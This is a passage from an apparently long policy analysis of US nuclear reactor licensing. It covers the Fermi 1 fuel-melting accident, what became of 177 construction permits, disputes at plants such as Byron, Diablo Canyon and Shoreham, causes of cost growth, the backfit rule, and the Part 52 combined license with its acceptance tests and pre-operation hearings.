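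Douglas's rule would also have had drawbacks. Some of what the AEC wanted to know about a new kind of reactor could be learned only by building one, and the AEC estimated that doing the research during construction would save PRDC several years. If applied strictly, the rule might have limited private companies to designs the government had already tried. The industry was barely five years old, and Congress had passed the Act partly to bring private money into it.

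### What happened at Fermi 1

Construction hardly paused during the five-year dispute. After the appeals court ordered work to stop, PRDC obtained a stay that let it keep building. It filled the main cooling system with sodium in December 1960, six months before Brennan wrote that it "may be that an operating license will never be issued."

The operators started the first chain reaction in August 1963. For more than two years they kept the reactor's heat output below 1 megawatt, although the maximum for its first load of fuel was 200 megawatts. In November 1964 the advisory committee, which had been unable to vouch for the design in 1956, approved operation at up to 200 megawatts. The AEC issued the high-power license in December 1965, more than nine years after the construction permit.

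The operators then raised the power in stages. In June 1966 instruments showed that the sodium leaving some fuel assemblies, the bundles of fuel rods that make up the core, was 20 to 25 percent hotter than the rest. During a 60-hour run at half power in August, it was 40 to 47 percent hotter. Lochbaum (2016) writes in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, an article for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, that the staff suspected faulty temperature sensors. They shut the reactor down and moved four assemblies to see whether the high readings would move with them.

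The operators restarted the reactor on October 4. The next afternoon, at about 15 percent of full power, the high readings were still there, and the operators had pulled the control rods out further than they had expected to. (In Lochbaum's earlier account, the power was 50 percent.) Then the radiation alarms went off. Dampers closed the ventilation ducts automatically, and the operators shut the reactor down. Fuel in two assemblies had partly melted. According to the NRC's *Fermi*, a summary of the plant's history, there was no abnormal release to the environment.

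Investigators found a crumpled sheet of zirconium under the core. It came from a safety feature, though newspapers reported that it was a beer can left by a builder. Late in the project, someone had asked what would happen if the core melted and the fuel collected at the bottom of the vessel, where the chain reaction might restart. The engineers installed cone-shaped metal guides there to spread the molten fuel and covered them with zirconium to resist the heat. Two of the covers broke loose, and the flowing sodium carried them up against the core. Lochbaum (2013), in *Meltdown Proof*, reports that they blocked about 97 percent of the flow to the two assemblies. PRDC later concluded that the guides were unnecessary and removed them.

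The repairs took nearly four years. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) supported a restart. By then PRDC had fitted guards to keep debris from blocking the fuel assemblies in the main part of the core, and a device to detect malfunctions. The reactor ran again in July 1970. In November 1972, with its fuel nearly used up, PRDC decided to close it permanently. *Time* put the plant's cost at $85 million, almost twice the estimate at the time of the court case, though the two figures may not cover the same things.

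### Who was right?

Events supported Brennan on the issue the scientists argued about in 1956. The instability seen in Idaho did not cause the accident, and the advisers were satisfied with the design by 1964. The public suffered no known harm. The investors had a plant that worked badly for a few years, which is roughly the risk they had agreed to take.

The accident is weak evidence for the unions' remedy, a full safety review before construction. Touran (2022), a nuclear engineer, says the zirconium covers were added in 1959, three years after the permit, so a full review in 1956 could not have examined them. The unions could answer that PRDC would then have needed a complete design, and AEC approval for any later addition. That might have helped, but the AEC licensed the finished plant in 1965 with the covers in place. Lochbaum argues that the designers would have prevented the accident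 if they had asked what would happen if a cover came loose. Asking that question did not require a finished plant.

Brooks's prediction of surprises in apparently trivial details proved the most accurate, and an extra piece of sheet metal was one such detail. The prototype he wanted might have exposed the fault, but only if it had contained the same part. Raising the power in stages gave two warnings, but they were useful only if the operators believed their instruments. There is no evidence that money or the schedule made them doubt the readings.

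Fermi 1 barely tests Douglas's argument about momentum, because the AEC would have licensed the reactor whether the evidence persuaded the commissioners or they could not bring themselves to reject a finished plant. The AEC did keep the reactor below 1 megawatt for two years, and that caution is slight evidence against him. But the safe outcome is little evidence of whether the AEC's standard was high enough, since the reactor had run only briefly at higher power. Testing whether a regulator can resist the momentum requires looking at finished or nearly finished plants that it had good reason to refuse.

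## Did the second review stop unsafe plants, and what did it cost?

The regulator never made a final decision to refuse an operating license to a company that had built a commercial reactor under a construction permit. A licensing board refused one in January 1984, but the NRC licensed the plant for full power the following year. The NRC had other ways to stop a plant, though. It suspended a license, ordered builders to stop work and demanded repairs, and some owners abandoned their plants rather than pay for the repairs.

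### The count

The AEC and the NRC issued 177 construction permits for power reactors between 1955 and 1979, and then none through September 2024, according to NRC's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024*. Its yearly figures add up to 133 full-power operating licenses. (The printed total is 132, probably because it omits Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, which got its license in 2015, more than 40 years after its permit.) The other 44 permits never led to full-power operation, and NRC's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* accounts for 41 of them.

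| What became of the 177 permits | Reactors |
|---|---|
| The reactor received a full-power operating license | 133 |
| The owner canceled the reactor | 41 |
| The owner never finished the reactor, which is missing from the NRC's list of cancellations | 3 |
| The regulator finally refused an operating license | 0 |

The three missing reactors are probably Bellefonte 1 and 2 in Alabama and Callaway 2 in Missouri. Owners also dropped 52 reactors while the NRC was reviewing their applications for construction permits.

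Safety reviews explain only some of these cancellations. In the second half of 1974, utilities deferred about half of their nuclear projects. The AEC attributed this to worsening finances and lower demand forecasts, in a report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, blamed a series of events that began with the 1973-74 recession and ended with the Three Mile Island accident. Owners canceled 36 of the 41 reactors in 1980 or later, when borrowing was expensive and new safety requirements were arriving, so the two causes are hard to separate.

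The NRC has refused combined licenses for reactors that had not been built. In 2013 it turned down Calvert Cliffs 3 in Maryland because a French company owned the applicant. Utility Dive called this the first refusal for a commercial reactor that the NRC had upheld. An NRC list also shows the application for Aurora, a small reactor designed by Oklo, as denied in 2022. Justice Douglas's argument about momentum would predict that refusals come before construction, but the grounds here were foreign ownership and missing information, so these cases are poor evidence of how the NRC would treat a dangerous fault in a finished plant.

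### Six disputed plants

The six best-known disputes ended differently, and the NRC made the final decision in only some of them. The dollar amounts below are approximate and not adjusted for inflation, and published figures differ in how much interest they include.

| Plant | How complete | Money spent | What reviewers or opponents found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byron, Illinois | Unit 1 nearly finished in January 1984 | About $3 billion on two units | Doubts about the qualifications of contractors' inspectors | A licensing board refused the license, then allowed it after more evidence |
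| Diablo Canyon, California | Unit 1 finished in 1981 | Over $2 billion by 1981, over $5 billion in the end | Errors in the earthquake design | The NRC suspended the license for more than two years, then restored it |
| Zimmer, Ohio | About 97 percent, by the owners' estimate | About $1.7 billion | Breakdown of quality assurance | The NRC stopped most work, and the owners converted the plant to coal |
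| Midland, Michigan | About 85 percent | Roughly $4 billion on two units | Sinking foundations and poor quality control | The owner abandoned it |
| Shoreham, New York | Finished | About $5.5 billion | No evacuation plan that the county or state would support | The NRC licensed it, but the owner gave it up in a deal with the state |
| Seabrook, New Hampshire | Unit 1 finished, Unit 2 about a quarter built | About $6 billion | No evacuation plan that Massachusetts would support | The NRC licensed Unit 1, and the owners canceled Unit 2 |

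**Byron** is the only refusal in the table. On January 13, 1984, an NRC licensing board, which hears disputed cases, turned down Commonwealth Edison's application to run the plant. The opponents' *Proposed Supplemental Initial Decision* records that the company won on seven of the eight disputed issues but lost on quality assurance because it had not met its burden of proof.

According to a filing in the NRC's records, the problem began with one item in an inspection report. The staff had questioned the qualifications of inspectors who worked for the contractors, because the procedures for certifying them seemed defective. The board therefore could not tell whether the plant was badly built, because the people who had checked the work might not have been competent.

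Commonwealth Edison appealed, and the NRC's appeal board sent the case back for another hearing on particular quality issues. The company had meanwhile started reinspecting work passed by the inspectors whose reliability was in doubt. After hearing evidence about the reinspections, the licensing board ruled for the company and withdrew its order. NRC's *Commercial Nuclear Power Reactor Operating Licenses* lists Byron 1 under 1985. In effect, the refusal required the company to produce better evidence, which it could do without rebuilding the plant.

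The hearing took place only because local opponents had asked for one. One of them, the League of Women Voters of Rockford, claimed in a statement to the NRC that its lawyer had exposed "serious quality assurance deficiencies that would not have been litigated otherwise." The League had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a licensing board of this kind mostly decides the issues the parties bring to it.

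Pacific Gas and Electric originally planned to start the **Diablo Canyon** plant in 1973, according to Wilson Quarterly (1985). After construction began, geologists reported a fault a few miles offshore, and the company had to reassess the plant for a stronger earthquake and reinforce it. In September 1981 the NRC licensed Unit 1 for low-power testing, but it later suspended the license.

Within days, a company engineer noticed a problem with the drawings. The two units are mirror images, and engineers had used a diagram of one to calculate earthquake loads on equipment in the other. The NRC suspended the license in November 1981, before the company loaded any fuel, and required outside engineers to check the design. They found more errors, and the company made extensive modifications. The commissioners restored the low-power license in April 1984 and approved full power that November.

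The second review had missed the mistake. Years of earthquake hearings had dealt with how hard the ground might shake, and nobody had checked carefully enough whether the engineers had used the right drawing. But because the license came in stages and the reactor had not yet started up, the NRC could stop the project without endangering the public.

The company had encountered an earthquake fault before, at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco. It gave up a planned reactor there in 1964, after AEC staff concluded that the site was unsuitable. By then it had dug a large hole but had no construction permit. At Diablo Canyon, it had spent far more by the time the fault was discovered, and the regulator let it strengthen the plant. The money already spent may have influenced that decision, but the geology also differed. The Bodega Bay fault ran through the excavation, and strengthening a building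 does little to protect it if the ground underneath ruptures.

Zimmer and Midland never reached the second decision. At Zimmer, some of the first serious allegations came from Thomas Applegate, a private investigator the utility had hired to look into timecard cheating. The NRC initially found little wrong. A larger investigation found missing records, doubtful welds and pressure on inspectors, and the NRC fined the utility $200,000 in 1981. In November 1982 the NRC stopped all safety-related construction. The owners learned that finishing the plant could roughly double its cost, and in January 1984 they announced plans to convert it to burn coal.

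In 1978, the emergency generator building at Midland began to sink into badly compacted soil. Consumers Power spent years on repairs and disputes with the NRC, lost the chemical company that had agreed to buy steam from the plant, and stopped work in July 1984. Midland was close to failing on both safety and business grounds, and it is unclear which would have ended the project alone.

The NRC argued that the owners could not prove that workers had built the plants correctly, but it did not find that either plant could never run safely. *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction*, a 1984 NRC staff report for Congress by Altman, Ankrum and Brach, examines Zimmer and several other troubled projects. It does not estimate how far the faults would have affected safety, so it can't show whether the review stopped a dangerous plant or a badly documented one.

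Shoreham and Seabrook faced a requirement that did not exist when they got their construction permits. In 1980, after Three Mile Island, the NRC decided not to license a plant without reasonable assurance that people nearby could be protected in an emergency. In practice, this required detailed plans for the area within about ten miles, which state and local governments normally wrote and carried out. A governor or county could now hold up a federal license by refusing to take part.

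Suffolk County on Long Island decided in 1983 that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the Shoreham plant, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The Long Island Lighting Company wrote its own evacuation plan, in which its employees would direct traffic. Reviewers also had to deal with a safety problem at the plant, because the crankshaft of an emergency diesel generator broke during a test that year. The NRC commissioners issued an order on low-power operation in May 1984, and in 1985 they allowed the company to run the reactor at up to 5 percent power.

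The NRC changed its rule in 1987 so that it could approve a utility's own plan if governments refused to cooperate. It gave Shoreham a full-power license in April 1989. By then the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar in return for rate increases, and it never ran the plant commercially. Shoreham is one of the 133 licensed reactors in the count above.

Seabrook is close to the Massachusetts border, and Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts refused to take part in evacuation planning for the towns in his state. Unit 1 was finished in 1986 but did not get its full-power license until March 1990. Its lead owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, went bankrupt in January 1988. Unlike Shoreham, Seabrook had the support of its own state government, which is probably why it went into commercial operation and Shoreham never did. Both disputes were partly about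 safety, since an evacuation plan matters if a reactor fails, but neither governor had to show that a failure was likely.

### What the reviews caught and what they missed

Licensing reviewers approved Three Mile Island Unit 2, which had the worst accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. The NRC issued the plant's operating license in February 1978, and in March 1979 a relief valve stuck open. Operators misread what was happening and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted.

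A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the equipment at Three Mile Island would have kept the accident minor if people had not made mistakes. It criticized the NRC for concentrating on large, sudden pipe breaks and neglecting smaller failures and operator training. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but nobody passed an effective warning to Three Mile Island. A reviewer who checked Three Mile Island thoroughly against the rules of 1978 could still have approved it, because those rules did not adequately cover these problems.

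The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama exposed a similar gap. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the material that sealed the cable openings. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one unit's safety equipment, according to an NRC timeline. Regulators had reviewed the plant twice but had not recognized that one fire could disable so many systems by damaging their cables.

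Both accidents led to new requirements, and the second approval gave the NRC a convenient time to impose them. The NRC issued no full-power licenses in 1979 and two in 1980, while it worked out what to change. It then told owners to put an engineer with accident training on every shift, install instruments that showed whether relief valves were open, review the layout of control rooms and set up emergency centers. One new rule, quoted on an NRC page, extended quality assurance to all equipment "important to safety." Owners of finished plants wanted to start selling electricity, so they had a strong reason to comply quickly.

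The NRC applied many of the same changes to plants that already had licenses, so it did not strictly need a second approval to require them. But the second approval let it make applicants finish the work before the reactor started, whereas operating plants usually got deadlines. The NRC issued 52 of the 133 full-power licenses after the accident.

The NRC also granted operating permission in steps. For 1980, EIA's *Nuclear Generating Units, 1955-2011* records five licenses for low-power testing and two for full power.

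Having a second review also made regulators less careful during construction. Altman and colleagues found that the NRC had set a higher threshold for acting on faults in unfinished plants than in running ones. Its staff reasoned that an unfueled plant threatened nobody, and they expected intensive testing before the operating license to reveal any serious faults. Inspectors visited irregularly, examined paperwork closely, were slow to connect separate findings, and paid the least attention to design work.

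But a test of a finished plant does not check everything. A pump can be run until it fails, but nobody can test a wall in an earthquake, and a bad weld may hold for years. On several projects, the NRC learned how widespread the faults were only after it sent a team of inspectors for several weeks, often in response to an allegation from outside the agency. By then, much of the work was buried in concrete or hidden behind other equipment.

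Altman and colleagues recommended more inspectors based permanently at construction sites, regular team inspections, and independent audits throughout construction. They also proposed making construction permits conditional on the company later demonstrating that it could manage the project. All of these would add checks between the two approvals, when builders can still reach a faulty weld.

### How costs and schedules grew

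Over the 1970s, the time needed to plan, license and build a nuclear plant grew from six or seven years to ten or eleven, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (1979). Byron 2 took about eleven years just to get from construction permit to operating license, according to the dates in NRC's *Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors*. In the late 1980s, GAO put the lead time at up to 15 years.

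Costs exceeded estimates well before Three Mile Island. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, a 1978 study by the economists William Montgomery and James Quirk, found that plants ordered in 1965 would likely cost $240 per kilowatt of capacity, up from utilities' first estimate of $120. For plants ordered in 1968, the figure rose from $155 to $460. These increases include general inflation. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office used data from EIA's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* to calculate that 75 plants begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their estimates, excluding inflation and interest.

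Delays at the second approval are expensive because of interest. A utility that has borrowed $2 billion at 10 percent owes $200 million in interest for every year its finished plant stands idle. A year's delay at the construction permit costs very little by comparison, because the company has not yet paid for construction. Seabrook 1 waited almost four years after completion, during a period of high interest rates.

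Unfinished designs also drove up costs. In the 1960s and 1970s utilities often began building before much of the detailed engineering was done, so engineers were still designing the plant while crews built it. If a newly drawn pipe needed space where a cable tray was already installed, the utility had to move one of them, redo the earthquake calculations for its supports, and have the new work inspected and recorded.

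Lochbaum (2014) points out in *Nuclear Licensing* that builders could reroute pipes or install newer equipment without asking the NRC first. This helped them solve small problems, but it also let them start building before they had settled the design.

Altman and colleagues cite a 1979 study of ten power projects that the University of Texas did for the US Department of Energy. Each craftsman lost an average of 6.3 hours a week waiting for materials, 5.7 hours redoing work and 5 hours because too many people were working in the same place. Waiting for inspections took 2.7 hours, the least of the six main causes, which together took up almost 27 hours a week. However, some of the rework may have come from new safety rules, so regulation may have caused more of the lost time than the inspection figure shows.

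### Regulation, management or design?

The NRC staff's best evidence that regulation was not the main problem was St. Lucie 2 in Florida. Florida Power and Light built it in about six years, roughly half the industry average, and it went through the same regulatory process as plants that took much longer. Its design was almost complete at the start because it closely resembled St. Lucie 1, which the company had just finished with the same engineering firm. A nine-month licensing delay also gave managers time to plan the work and order materials before construction began.

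Arizona Public Service had never built a nuclear plant before Palo Verde, but it made up for this by hiring people who had and giving one experienced contractor the main jobs. Altman and colleagues concluded that the worst quality problems came from utility managers who did not control their projects. Several had built coal plants and assumed that a nuclear plant would be much the same. The NRC had made this worse by granting permits without looking closely at whether the companies could manage the work.

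One should be a little wary of a regulator's report that mostly blames the companies it regulates. The staff did criticize the NRC heavily, and admitted that growing numbers of required changes could overwhelm even competent managers. But they chose a small number of projects and decided in advance which to count as successful. The National Academies' *Nuclear Power* (1992) quotes a similar conclusion from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which was separate from the NRC. The Office listed increasing regulation among the industry's financial risks, but thought enough utilities had built reactors within acceptable cost limits to show that the difficulties could be overcome.

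Comparing plants built under the same rules can show that management affected costs, but not how much the rules added, since they raised costs at well-run plants too. The two causes also interacted, because a slow project was more likely to be under construction when a new requirement arrived, and the work needed to meet it slowed the project further.

Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman (2007) calculated the lifetime cost of electricity from 99 US reactors, including construction costs and interest. The results ranged from about 3 to 14 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2004 dollars. Most reactors were toward the lower end, but a minority were far more expensive. The method is good for measuring how large a utility's unexpected costs could be, but less useful for deciding who caused them.

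Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, about 58 percent of all those ever built. They used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if each plant were built instantly. US costs fell in the early years, then roughly tripled before the Three Mile Island accident. The 51 reactors that were under construction when the accident happened and were finished later cost about $1,800 to $11,000 per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars. Costs rose much more slowly in several other countries and fell for a time in South Korea. The researchers concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently grow more expensive.

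Koomey, Hultman and the energy researcher Arnulf Grubler objected that overnight cost leaves out the expense that long construction creates. Alexander Gilbert, Benjamin Sovacool and their colleagues also objected to leaving out interest and cost overruns, and they questioned the reliability of figures from countries where outsiders can't check the accounts. Lovering and her colleagues replied that interest rates depend on the economy and the borrower, so including interest makes plants from different countries and decades hard to compare.

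Overnight cost, which leaves out interest, is the better measure of whether engineers got better at building reactors. It is nearly useless for measuring what a late review costs, because the main cost of leaving a finished plant idle is interest. Even so, the rise in costs before 1979 is strong evidence that the Three Mile Island accident that year did not cause all of the increase. The large differences between countries suggest that the way the US organized and regulated construction contributed to it.

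Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues (2020) at MIT tried to separate the causes of rising costs in more detail, using five decades of US data and models of individual plant components. More than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" expenses outside the standard reactor hardware, such as engineering services and worker supervision. Later plants of a given design tended to cost more than the first one. They also found that the cost of the airtight containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Workers also installed materials more slowly than the industry expected.

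This is better evidence on causes, but regulation can still be behind "soft" costs. A supervisor who checks that a weld has the right paperwork may be there because of an NRC rule, or because the last crew did the weld badly. The physicist Bernard Cohen, who defended nuclear power, argued in 1990 that tighter regulation had quadrupled the cost of plants. Charles Komanoff, an analyst who often worked for the industry's critics, also thought safety standards were the main reason costs rose in the 1970s, but he regarded the added expense as the cost of dealing with real hazards that became more obvious as more reactors ran.

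The evidence supports attributing a substantial part of the rise in costs to regulation, but not most of the difference between good and bad projects. It does not separate the effect of the operating license review from that of other regulation. Regulators could have imposed most of the new requirements under any licensing system, and no study has a control group of American plants from the 1970s that needed only one approval.

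The public hearings were also blamed for delays. Environmental Law Reporter (1981) argued that two court decisions would worsen a "licensing logjam" by widening public participation. In one of them, *Sholly v. NRC*, people living near Three Mile Island wanted a hearing before the NRC let the owner release radioactive gas. The court held that the NRC had to hold a requested hearing before changing a license. Congress largely reversed that result in the same 1983 law that ordered the study by Altman and colleagues, letting changes that involved no significant hazard take effect before a hearing. The case concerned changes to existing licenses, so it is weak evidence that hearings delayed plants still waiting for a license.

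### The backfit rule

The NRC tried to limit late demands through section 50.109 of its regulations, the backfit rule. The AEC had adopted an early version in 1970, but staff seldom used it formally. New requirements often reached utilities as guidance, letters or comments during a review, and a company waiting for a license was in a poor position to argue. In 1985 the NRC replaced the rule with a much stricter one.

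Under the 1985 rule, a backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organization that the NRC requires because of a regulation issued or reinterpreted after a cutoff date. For plants with construction permits issued after October 21, 1985, the cutoff is the date of the permit. For plants already under construction then, it is six months before the NRC accepted the operating license application for review. To require a backfit, the staff must show in a written analysis that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that this increase justifies the cost at that plant.

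For years, the NRC's backfit analyses valued each person-rem of radiation avoided at $1,000. Person-rem is the sum of the doses to everyone exposed. On that figure alone, a change costing $10 million would have to prevent about 10,000 person-rem to be worthwhile. The rule also says that the NRC will not delay a licensing decision while its staff prepare a backfit analysis, so the company does not pay interest while waiting for it.

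There are three large exceptions. The NRC does not have to weigh costs if a change is needed to bring a plant into compliance with existing rules, if it is needed to ensure adequate protection of the public, or if the NRC is redefining what counts as adequate. The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the 1985 rule, and in 1987 the D.C. Circuit struck it down because it did not make clear that cost was irrelevant to adequate protection. The NRC issued a corrected version in 1988, and the same court upheld it in 1989.

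The rule would have done little for most of the six disputed plants. Byron, Diablo Canyon, Zimmer and Midland were in trouble because their owners could not show they had met existing requirements. A cost analysis could not have made New York's governor cooperate with an evacuation plan. The rule addressed a real complaint, that requirements kept changing during construction, but it came after the AEC and NRC had issued all 177 permits in the count.

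Kemmerer is one of the first power reactors to have a construction permit issued after the 1985 cut-off date. Under the rule, TerraPower should have some protection against new requirements from the date of its permit. But the NRC has not approved its detailed design, and the rule still lets the staff find that the design falls short of existing requirements. If the staff decide that TerraPower's finished heat exchangers do not adequately separate the sodium from the salt, the company probably can't call that a backfit.

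## How does the combined license put the safety decision before construction?

TerraPower got its construction permit while the heat exchangers between its sodium and its salt were still a concept. If it had applied for a combined license, it would have had to give the NRC a final design for them first. The NRC would have judged that design before construction, and afterwards would mostly have checked whether TerraPower had built what it promised.

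The NRC issued the rules for this route, Part 52 of its regulations, on April 18, 1989. By then plant costs had risen sharply, partly because utilities were designing plants while building them. In *Nuclear Information Resource Service v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit called this "design-as-you-go" and described the NRC's response, adding requirements during construction, as "regulate-as-you-go." The court quoted a 1981 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which found that almost every US reactor was one of a kind. That made it hard to verify the safety of any one plant or apply its lessons to others.

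The NRC asked Congress several times to change the licensing law. When that failed, it set out in 1987 to make the changes itself under the existing Act. It wanted companies to build standard designs and wanted to settle as many safety and environmental questions as possible before construction.

### The site, the design and the plant

Part 52 lets the NRC approve a site, a design and a complete plant at different times. A company can get an early site permit years before it applies to build. A reactor vendor can get a design certification, which the NRC issues as a regulation after inviting public comment and possibly holding a hearing. Any number of plants can then use the certified design. A company that wants to build applies for a combined license, and its application can refer to a site permit, a certified design, both or neither.

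| Approval | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Early site permit (up to 20 years in the 1989 rules) | The site suits a reactor that stays within stated limits | Which reactor, and permission to build it |
| Design certification (15 years in the 1989 rules, renewable) | The standard design is safe | The parts of the plant that depend on the site |
| Combined license | The final design, the site and the match between them | Whether the finished plant passes the tests in the license |

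If an application uses a certified design, the NRC makes no new findings on that design. Opponents can't contest the design at the combined license hearing, but they can still contest how it connects to the parts designed for the site. If the application also uses an approved site, the only question left about the design or the site is whether the design falls within the site permit's limits.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), opponents could raise an environmental issue again if the reactor did not fit the site permit's limits, if the permit proceeding had left a significant issue unresolved, or if they had new and significant information.

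Vendors were slow to benefit from Part 52. According to the NRC's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants* (2007), the agency certified its first two designs in May 1997, eight years after adopting the rule. It certified two more by 2006, including the AP1000, which companies later chose for the Vogtle and Summer plants.

### What the NRC must find before construction

Under section 52.97 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Issuance of combined licenses*, the NRC must make several findings before issuing a combined license. It must find that the application meets the Atomic Energy Act and the regulations, that the company has the technical ability and the money for the work, and that the license will not harm national security or public health and safety. It must also complete its environmental findings and notify other agencies where the law requires it.

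The most important finding is that there is reasonable assurance that the plant "will be constructed and will operate in conformity with" the license and the law. Under Part 50, the NRC makes its final judgment on safe operation when the plant is substantially complete. Under Part 52, it makes that judgment before construction begins, which it can do because the applicant supplies a final design rather than a preliminary one.

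The NRC must then write into the license the inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC) that will show whether the company has kept its promises. Under section 52.97(b), these must be "necessary and sufficient" to provide reasonable assurance about the finished plant. The NRC has therefore already decided that meeting every criterion provides enough assurance, so if the plant does, the agency does not ask again whether it is safe.

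Any gap in the list of tests is therefore serious. The NRC approved Three Mile Island Unit 2 in 1978 under rules that did not adequately cover stuck valves and operator training. A list of tests based on those rules would probably have had the same gaps, and the plant could have passed every test on it.

### One entry, from license to closure

Each entry has a design commitment, a way of checking it and an acceptance criterion. The following invented and much simplified entry shows how the parts fit together.

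| Design commitment | Inspection, test or analysis | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Each emergency pump can supply enough water to cool the core | Run each installed pump against the pressure expected in an accident and measure the flow | Each pump delivers at least 500 gallons a minute |

The argument about the number 500 takes place before construction. The company has to justify it in the application, the NRC's staff review it, and opponents can challenge it at the combined license hearing, unless the number comes from a certified design. The issued license includes the entry in an appendix.

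The rest of the process follows section 52.99 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Inspection during construction; ITAAC schedules and notifications; NRC notices*. The company gives the NRC a schedule for its tests within a year of receiving the license or when construction starts, whichever is later. It then updates the schedule every six months, and every 30 days in the year before it plans to load fuel. It can buy and install the pumps at its own risk before the NRC accepts any test result.

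If one pump delivers only 480 gallons, the company can repair or replace it and run the test again. Or it can ask the NRC to amend the license, perhaps because a new analysis shows that 470 gallons would be enough. An amendment gives opponents another chance to ask for a hearing. If the entry came from a certified design, the company also needs an exemption from the certification.

The company performs the tests, although the 1992 court ruling described them as tests the NRC would conduct. When the pumps pass, the company sends the NRC a closure notification with enough information to show the result. According to the NRC's *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC)*, NRC inspectors examine the related work on site and agency staff review each notification. The agency publishes notices of the tests it accepts and makes the company's notifications public.

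The pump then has to stay in good condition, possibly for years, while construction continues around it. If a worker damages it, the original test becomes weak evidence that it works. Under the NRC's *Requirements for Maintenance of Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria* (2012), the company must report new information that materially changes the basis for a closed entry and show that the pump still meets the criterion.

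Once every entry is closed, the company notifies the NRC, and the staff recommend whether to let the plant operate. After the NRC finds that the plant meets all the criteria, the entries expire. From then on, other license conditions and the ordinary rules on changing a plant apply to the pump.

The strength of this system is that the company and the regulator agree on the criteria for passing before either knows the result. An official could interpret "reasonable assurance" leniently for a finished plant, but has almost no room to do so when a pump delivers 480 gallons against a criterion of 500. However, a written test catches only the problems that the people who wrote it anticipated. At Fermi 1, the loose zirconium covers blocked the cooling, and a test of pump flow at the start would have found nothing wrong.

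### The hearing before operation

Section 52.103 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Operation under a combined license*, covers the last approval. It sets deadlines by counting back from the date the company plans to load fuel.

| Time before planned fuel loading | What happens |
|---|---|
| 270 days | The company has told the NRC its planned date, and updates it every 30 days |
| 225 days | The company explains how it will complete any tests still outstanding |
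| 180 days or more | The NRC publishes a notice, and the public has 60 days to request a hearing |
| Fuel loading | The NRC aims to have decided any dispute by this date, or within 180 days of its notice if that is later |

Someone who wants a hearing must show that the plant has missed, or will miss, at least one acceptance criterion. They must also show that the specific consequence for operation would undermine reasonable assurance that the public is adequately protected. Both showings must be "prima facie", meaning that the evidence would support the claim if nobody answered it.

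In the pump example, an opponent might have evidence that the company used a faulty flow meter and that the pump delivers 400 gallons. The opponent would also have to explain which accident would then overheat the core. An argument that the criterion should have been 600 gallons would fail, because the license has settled that question. An environmental objection would also fail, because the NRC's *Public hearings on Commission findings that inspections, tests, analyses, and acceptance criteria* (2007) excludes such objections from this hearing.

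Opponents may also have to make their case early. If the NRC publishes its notice 180 days before fuel loading, the 60-day period for requesting a hearing ends about four months before loading. The company may not have finished testing by then, in which case opponents have to argue from its description of tests it has yet to perform.

They therefore depend heavily on what the company discloses, and the commissioners disagreed about how much that should be when they revised Part 52. In the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2007), Chairman Dale Klein wrote that notifications should give a prospective opponent a reasonable basis for judging whether the company had finished each test. Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield wanted to remove the requirement for "sufficient" information because he thought it unclear, but the word stayed in the rule. He also thought a company should not have to submit more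 than the staff needed for their own finding.

The five commissioners decide whether to grant a hearing. If they grant one, they must also decide whether there is reasonable assurance that the plant can run safely in the meantime. If there is, they must let it run, so the reactor can start before an opponent's hearing is over.

Anyone who thinks the license itself is wrong can petition the NRC to change it. Before the disputed activity begins, the NRC must decide whether it needs to act immediately, but it doesn't have to hold a hearing. The petition doesn't stop fuel loading unless the NRC issues an order that takes effect immediately.

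In 1984 the licensing board refused the Byron plant a license because the company had not proved that its contractors' inspectors were competent. The opponents did not have to identify a bad weld. Under section 52.103 they would have faced a much harder test. They would have had to connect the doubts about the inspectors to a particular criterion and then to a danger in operation, and they might not have got a hearing at all.

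### The lawsuit and the statute

Citizens' groups, including the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, challenged Part 52 in court. They argued that section 185 of the Atomic Energy Act required a separate construction permit first, and that the public was entitled to a full hearing once the plant was finished.

In *Nuclear Information and Resource Service v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1990), a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit partly sided with the challengers. Chief Judge Patricia Wald called their objection to a single license "overly formal", since the Atomic Energy Act also allows the NRC to combine several activities in one license. But the panel struck down the NRC's rules on the final hearing and the final finding.

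Section 185 requires the NRC to find, after construction, that the plant will operate in conformity with the Act. The panel held that the NRC could not simply infer this from the fact that the plant met its acceptance criteria. It also held that the public must have an opportunity for a hearing on significant new information that emerges after the NRC issues the license and bears on the finding.

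A majority of the court's active judges voted in March 1991 to rehear the case, and in July 1992 the full court reversed that part of the ruling. Judge David Sentelle, who had sat on the original panel, wrote the new opinion. Wald, joined by two other judges, dissented on the hearing for new safety information, and a fourth judge dissented in part.

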